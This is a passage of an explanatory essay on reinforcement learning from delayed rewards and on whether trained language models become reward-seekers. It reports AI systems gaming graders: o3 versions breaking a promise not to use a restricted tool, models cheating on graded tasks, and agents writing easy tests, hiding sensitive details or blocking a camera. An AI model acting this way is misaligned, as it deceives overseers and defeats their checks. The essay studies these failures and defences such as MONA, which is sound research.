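Without its random rewards, the corridor has an effective horizon of 1. The agent tries taking the key once, acts at random afterwards and still gets the 10 at the door. But suppose the delay is still ten steps and the door opens only if the agent also makes the right one of two moves at each of steps 1 to 10. Random play then succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so taking the key looks like a loss of almost 1. The key looks worthwhile only if the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the first eight actions.

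Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 game levels and puzzles in which the same action always has the same result. In about two-thirds of them, the agent could act perfectly by choosing the action that did best when followed by random play. This was true of 84% of the 95 that PPO, a common learning algorithm, solved within 5 million steps, and 40% of the 60 it didn't. Predictions based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for worst-case predictions based on the full length of a run.

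This is good evidence that the length of a delay alone is a poor predictor of how hard a task is to learn. But computing the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment, and the analysis covers only environments without randomness. It also doesn't account for how a neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar ones.

Ajeya Cotra used a third quantity, effective horizon length, in a 2020 forecast of the computation needed to train AI that would transform society. It is the average amount of data a model has to process before it is clear whether a small change has made the model better or worse. In the corridor, this takes one run with the key and one without, or 22 steps in total. With 900 random rewards, it takes about 22 runs of each kind, or about 40,000 steps. The delay is about 90 times as long, but the horizon length is about 1,800 times as long because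 of the extra noise.

Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines the idea that training computation grows in proportion to a task's horizon length, the time it takes to get feedback. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while running a company can take months or years, so estimates of the computation needed could differ by a factor of up to 100 million. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, tentatively concludes that the hypothesis is of little practical use for forecasting. Horizon length is hard to measure, and a model can learn most of what it needs from shorter tasks. Language models, for instance, first learn by predicting one token at a time.

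### How cost grows with the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested part of this in a deliberately simple environment. At each step, an agent sees a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Its answer doesn't affect which digit comes next. They varied the discount factor to set a horizon $h$ between 1 and 256 steps:

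$$\gamma=1-\frac{2}{h+1}.$$

The reward always came immediately, but an agent with a longer horizon also credited it to more of its earlier answers, which had not affected the reward. The experiment therefore measured how much worse an agent does when it allows for delays in a task that has none.

The theory predicts that the noise in each learning update has a fixed part, which comes from the task, and a part that grows almost in proportion to the horizon $h$. An agent can average out extra noise by collecting more experience, so the experience it needs should also be a constant plus an amount proportional to $h$. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, except at short horizons and for larger models.

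The constant matters most when the horizon is short. If the constant is 50 units and each step of horizon adds 1, going from a horizon of 1 to 10 raises the total from 51 to 60. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it from 1,050 to 10,050, almost tenfold. Scaling the total in proportion to the horizon would therefore overestimate how much it grows between short and moderately long horizons.

Real delays can require more training than this, because an agent may first have to discover actions that lead to a late reward. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that their environment removes this problem. In their comparison between tasks, a model of the same size needed, to use computation efficiently, about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on digits with a horizon of 1. They think longer delays may explain part of the gap, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

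Such forecasts also need a score that improves predictably with training. A game's usual score may jump when an agent learns one skill and then barely move, so Hilton and colleagues scored each agent by the least computation needed to match its performance. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used a variant of Elo, the chess rating system. In two game environments, they accurately predicted the results of training runs that used up to 100 times as much computation as the runs they based their predictions on.

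More data may not be enough if the horizon stays long. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) studied agents that learn from recorded data, using up to 1,000 times the usual amount. Many standard methods stopped improving well short of the best possible performance. Methods did much better when they shortened the horizon, either by passing value back several steps at a time or by having one policy choose nearby subgoals for another to reach.

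When each update in the corridor covers five steps, the door's reward takes three runs instead of eleven to reach the decision to take the key. An error in a predicted value also passes through fewer updates. This is a reason to shorten the learner's chain of predictions, but the performance measure can still cover the whole run.

### Long tasks and late outcomes in current agents

The best-known "time horizon" for AI agents measures task length, which is different from the time span of a performance measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model completes each one. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

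In March 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to measure such a capable model precisely.

A horizon of 14.5 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model worked or waited for a reward. A model may finish the same work in minutes, and it often gets useful feedback on the way from error messages and tests. Conversely, a short task can have a very late payoff. Choosing whether to take the key takes a person a few seconds, whether the door is ten steps away or ten thousand. METR's measure shows how much work a model can complete, which usually requires keeping track of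 a goal over many steps, but it doesn't show how well the model learns from a late reward.

Some benchmarks score agents on a late outcome. In Vending-Bench, released by Andon Labs in 2025, a language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day, and its score is its final net worth, including unsold stock. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while a person who tried once finished with $844. The model's average hides its worst run, in which it sold nothing and ended with $476.

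The second version of the benchmark lasts a simulated year and counts only the final bank balance. Unsold stock no longer adds to the score, so the best strategy is to stop ordering near the end and sell what is left. Kaelbling and colleagues note that with a fixed horizon, the best policy can change as time runs out. An owner who wanted the business to continue would prefer an agent that kept the machine full, although it would finish the year with less money in the bank.

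## The designer's score and the reward the agent pursues

The reward of 10 at the corridor's door can stand for the designer's goal, the signal that training uses to adjust the agent, or what the trained agent is trying to get. So far these have been the same, but they can differ. A designer who wants the door open may fit a sensor that gives a reward of 10 whenever the handle turns, and an agent trained with that sensor may learn to pursue keys, turned handles, open doors or the reward itself. As long as only the key turns the handle, an observer sees the same behaviour in all four cases.

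### Reward as a score for a design

A designer builds an agent by choosing two rules. One rule, $q$, determines how the agent's memory changes with each observation, and the policy, π, determines how the agent acts on that memory. The designer can't choose how the world produces observations or how it responds to actions. Suppose the designer cares only about the states of the world, $W_t$, and the agent's actions, $A_t$, and that these preferences add up from step to step. The best design is then

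$$(q^*,\pi^*)=\arg\max_{q,\,\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}R(W_t,A_t)\right].$$

Here the reward $R$ is a score for the design, and the agent need not observe it. A designer who knows the corridor can build an agent that always takes the key, and this agent averages a reward of 13.5 per run without ever observing it. Designers usually let an agent observe its rewards because they don't know the best policy and the agent has to learn it. Even then, other observations, such as the sight of the door opening, may give the agent the same information.

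The formula also doesn't count what is in the agent's memory. An agent that knows what the key is for but leaves it behind scores no better than one that knows nothing about it.

### Giving a limited agent a different reward

If reward is a score for the design, then any reward the agent itself tries to maximise is one more part that the designer can choose. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the designer's reward from the agent's internal reward, $R_I$, and look for the internal reward that leads to the best result for the designer:

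$$R_I^*=\arg\max_{R_I}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F_E(h)\mid h\sim\langle G(R_I,\theta),M\rangle\right].$$

Here $h$ is the history that the agent $G$ produces in the environment $M$, and θ stands for the agent's fixed limits, such as how far ahead it plans. The function $F_E$ totals or averages the designer's reward over $h$. Researchers call this the optimal reward problem.

In the corridor, a planner that looks only five steps ahead predicts a reward of 1 with the key and 2 without it, so it leaves the key behind. If the designer adds an internal bonus of 3 for taking the key, the planner predicts 4 with the key and 2 without it, so it takes the key. The designer's score, which excludes the bonus, rises from 4.5 to 13.5.

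Sorg and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated bird on a 3 × 3 grid of dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. In one experiment, the bird could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, while reaching the worm could require planning eight. When the worm is out of range, every action looks equally good to the bird, so it wanders at random.

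The internal reward therefore included a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current position, which made the bird search systematically. At some planning depths, the bonus helped as much as two extra steps of look-ahead. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead.

In a second experiment the bird could plan much further but couldn't see the worm unless they were in the same square. It still learned a model of the grid as if it could see everything relevant. The best internal reward that Sorg and colleagues found was

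$$R_I = 0.147\,\phi_E + 0.989\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $\phi_E$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. The table shows averages over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Planner rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Planner with the best internal reward | 74.5 |
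| Planner that tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The planner rewarded only for eating ate fewer than two worms per trial, far fewer than a bird moving at random. It probably kept returning to the place where it had last eaten, where a new worm never appears until the bird has eaten elsewhere. With the internal reward, an action the bird had not taken for ten steps earned about six times as much reward as eating a worm. The bird mostly pursued novelty, and as a result ate about 65% as often as the planner that kept track of the worm.

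Sorg and colleagues found these weights by simulating many agents in the environment, which a designer can't always do. The weights also suit a particular weakness in the agent. They conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate internal reward, and such a reward can do harm when conditions change. If someone removes the prize from the corridor, a planner that looks all eleven steps ahead should leave the key. But with the bonus of 3, it predicts 6.5 with the key and 4.5 without it, so it takes the key even though the key is now useless.

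### The argument that a capable agent will aim at reward

The designer chose the bird's internal reward. The designer of a large neural network chooses only the training reward, and training may produce an agent that pursues something else. One possibility that worries researchers is reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

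The argument for expecting reward-seeking has five premises:

1. Reward strengthens the patterns of thought that lead to it, as well as the actions.
2. A capable model can work out that a grader is scoring it and what the grader rewards.
3. Doing what the grader rewards earns at least as much as doing what the designer intended, and it earns more when the grader makes mistakes.
4. This strategy works on every task that has a grader, so training on any of them can strengthen it. Only tasks with keys strengthen a habit of taking keys.
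5. The model reasons this way at least occasionally early on, so there is something for reward to strengthen.

If all five hold, long and varied training should produce a model that aims at the reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the general approach the behavioral selection model, because it uses the consequences of patterns of thought, and how likely they were to begin with, to predict which ones survive training. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* compares the reward-seeker with a schemer, which seeks reward only to protect some long-term goal of its own and so also has to reason about why reward serves that goal. If this extra reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may fade and leave a plain reward-seeker.

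### Turner's objection and the replies

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that trained agents do not, in general, try to maximise reward. Reward changes the agent by strengthening whatever computation came before it. If a robot receives reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish and move towards it, and the robot may never represent the reward.

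The corridor illustrates his point. Suppose it has a button at step 0 that sets the reward counter to 1,000, and the agent never pressed it in training. A learner that works by the law of effect has no tendency to press the button, because pressing it has never been followed by reward. It takes keys because reward followed when it did so in training. Even if it learned what the button does, it would press it only if it had also come to pursue a high count.

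This is a good objection to the view that every reinforcement learner wants reward, and it applies to the early versions of most agents in this field. It is less effective against programs that search over predicted rewards. MuZero compares possible moves by the reward and value its model predicts, so it is built to pursue predicted reward. However, its model covers only the game, not the machine that computes the score.

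Language models also differ from the law-of-effect learner in the corridor because they are trained on text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before their training by reward begins, so they don't have to find the button by chance. Some already reason about what a grader will probably score highly, and when that reasoning leads to a higher score, training strengthens it by the mechanism Turner describes. Reward-seeking is therefore still possible under his objection, and depends on which thoughts occur early and how much they raise the score.

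Those early thoughts may matter a great deal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how a strategy that a model tries often at the start gets more practice, improves, and leaves less room for others. A model that begins with good task habits and rarely thinks about graders could master its tasks before reward-seeking spreads.

A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* points out that the debate also conflates whether the agent plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as part of the world that it can change. An agent could plan carefully to turn as many door handles as possible without ever considering tampering with the sensor. The designer would consider this a serious failure, but the agent would still be trying to turn handles.

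### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model of the competition between reward-seeking and ordinary task skills. Each run either includes reasoning about the grader or doesn't. In the simplest version of such a model, borrowed from evolutionary biology, the share $p$ of reward-seeking runs changes at the rate

$$\dot p = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{seek}}-r_{\text{local}}),$$

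where $r_{\text{seek}}$ and $r_{\text{local}}$ are the average rewards of runs with and without that reasoning. The toy model adds that each kind of run improves with practice, and that practice on one task carries over to similar ones. On a single task, ordinary skill may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and the difference in reward then disappears.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in one run in 1,000, and training on one task multiplies the odds of this by 7 before ordinary skill catches up. The share of such runs rises to only about 0.7%. If training on four different tasks multiplies the odds by 7 each time, the share reaches about 71%. This assumes the habit of reasoning about graders carries over completely between tasks and ordinary skills don't carry over at all.

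In simulations with less extreme assumptions, *Physics of RL* found that more varied training made up for a lower starting share of reward-seeking. This required reward-seeking to bring an advantage on average and to carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills. The second condition is more doubtful because, as another reader notes, arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with graders. The toy model also leaves out the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires, which matters if training penalises long answers.

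One can test the first premise, that reward strengthens whatever goes with it, on real networks. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in the average level of a trait $z$ into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

Here $w$ measures success. The first part is selection, which raises a trait that tends to accompany success, and the second is any change in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

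Suppose the agent takes the key in half of its runs, and whistles in 80% of the runs with the key and 20% of those without. If it copied its past runs in proportion to their total reward, the share of runs with whistling would rise from 50% to 65%, even though whistling earns no reward. A habit of thinking about graders could spread in the same way if it were more common in successful runs, even if it didn't cause their success.

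*Trait Hitchhiking* tracked three features of a language model's internal activity as it trained on school mathematics problems with GRPO, the group-based method described earlier. At the start, one feature was correlated with correct answers, one with wrong answers, and one with neither. The direction in which a feature changed matched its initial correlation with reward, but the size and course of the change differed between features. The features levelled off while the model's accuracy was still improving. These results support the first premise for simple features over short training, but leave open whether something as complex as reward-seeking spreads in the same way.

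Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. The researchers verified it across different training set-ups and models. A direct test of whether varied training favours reward-seeking would train some copies of a model on narrow tasks and others on varied tasks, using the same amount of compute for each, and then measure how strongly each copy acts to satisfy its grader.

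### Measuring what a model pursues

That is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a model that shares its designer's aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the designer wants. Højmark and colleagues tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, much as outcome devaluation changes the value of a rat's food.

They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy reads that graders reward a certain feature $f$ in computer code while users, say, prefer its opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the first copy's code has the feature, and $R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$ is how often the second copy's does, the measure is

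$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences. Otherwise, a model that learns that graders like a feature may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please users. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to please.

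They then applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the models' behavior changed comparatively little across versions. Later versions had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, not just more willing to believe invented documents.

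In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish its task without the tool. The documents describe a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one favours honesty and the other favours task completion. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
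|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The copies differ only in what they read, so this is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. The increase over training is less certain because it comes from a single training run. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The method doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

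It is also unclear how widely the result holds. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the original study, notes that o3 was almost certainly not trained to work with other agents, while newer models presumably are, so they may behave differently.

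An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 suggests that a model's behaviour depends heavily on whether it thinks it is facing a grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find, many of which invited cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but, like an ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It could be induced to do such things when the prompt said that a grader would score it and the grader was clearly visible. The training had taught it how to treat graded tasks but hardly affected the rest of its behaviour.

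Researchers can also look at what models write or represent while they work. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in at least some transcripts the model aimed at the grader without writing about it. Such transcripts show that a model can think about its grader, but an experimenter has to change that thought to show that it affects the model's actions. Højmark and colleagues cite one case in which Anthropic suppressed a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

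How often a model cheats does not establish whether it seeks reward. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan found in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%. A model can cheat out of a narrow habit without thinking about graders. Low rates are welcome, but a reward-seeker may behave honestly because it expects the grader to reward honesty. In the promise test, the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader would reward honesty.

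### MONA: cutting the link to later reward

A designer who can't be sure what an agent will pursue can limit what training strengthens. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which aims to keep training from strengthening multi-step plans that exploit a flaw in the reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, however far ahead the discount factor reaches. MONA credits the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

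$$r(s_t,a_t)+A(s_t,a_t).$$

The approval $A$ is the overseer's estimate at the time of how useful the action will be later. The agent has no reason to look beyond the present step, so all the foresight comes from the overseer.

In the corridor, an overseer who knows about the door can give an approval reward of 10 for taking the key. Taking the key then earns −1 + 10 = 9 immediately, with no ten-step delay. Now suppose there is also a can of paint at step 0, and an agent that sprays the door's sensor with it at step 10 receives 20 instead of 10. An ordinary learner that tries this often enough learns to take the paint, but a MONA learner doesn't, even if the overseer is unaware of the trick. The overseer sees no use for paint, so they don't approve taking it, and the reward at the door is never credited to actions at step 0.

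The overseer must base approval on foresight. If the overseer waited until the end of the run and approved whatever had led to a high reward, the paint would receive credit again.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. In the second, a language model summarised loan applications without revealing a sensitive detail, then made decisions for a grader biased on that detail. Ordinary training taught it to hide the detail in the summary. In the third, an agent in a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and ordinary training taught it to block a camera so that it could push in more. Training with MONA prevented the trick in all three settings, without any means of detecting it.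 The settings were small and the researchers knew each trick in advance, so the results show that the mechanism works but give little evidence of its value in large training runs.

The drawback is that the agent can't discover a good long-term plan that its overseer fails to recognise. If the can held oil that freed a jammed door, and the overseer didn't know this, a MONA agent would leave the can behind however many runs it completed. An ordinary learner could discover the oil's use by trial and error. MONA therefore gives up the main attraction of learning from delayed reward, the ability to find strategies nobody thought of. How much is lost depends on how good the overseer's predictions are.

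MONA also does not prevent tricks that pay off within a single step. If the paint is already beside the door, spraying the sensor earns a reward of 20 immediately, and a MONA agent learns to do it. An agent could likewise learn to choose whatever looks good to the overseer. It would still be a reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' sense, but its training would never have reinforced giving up approval now for a larger reward later.
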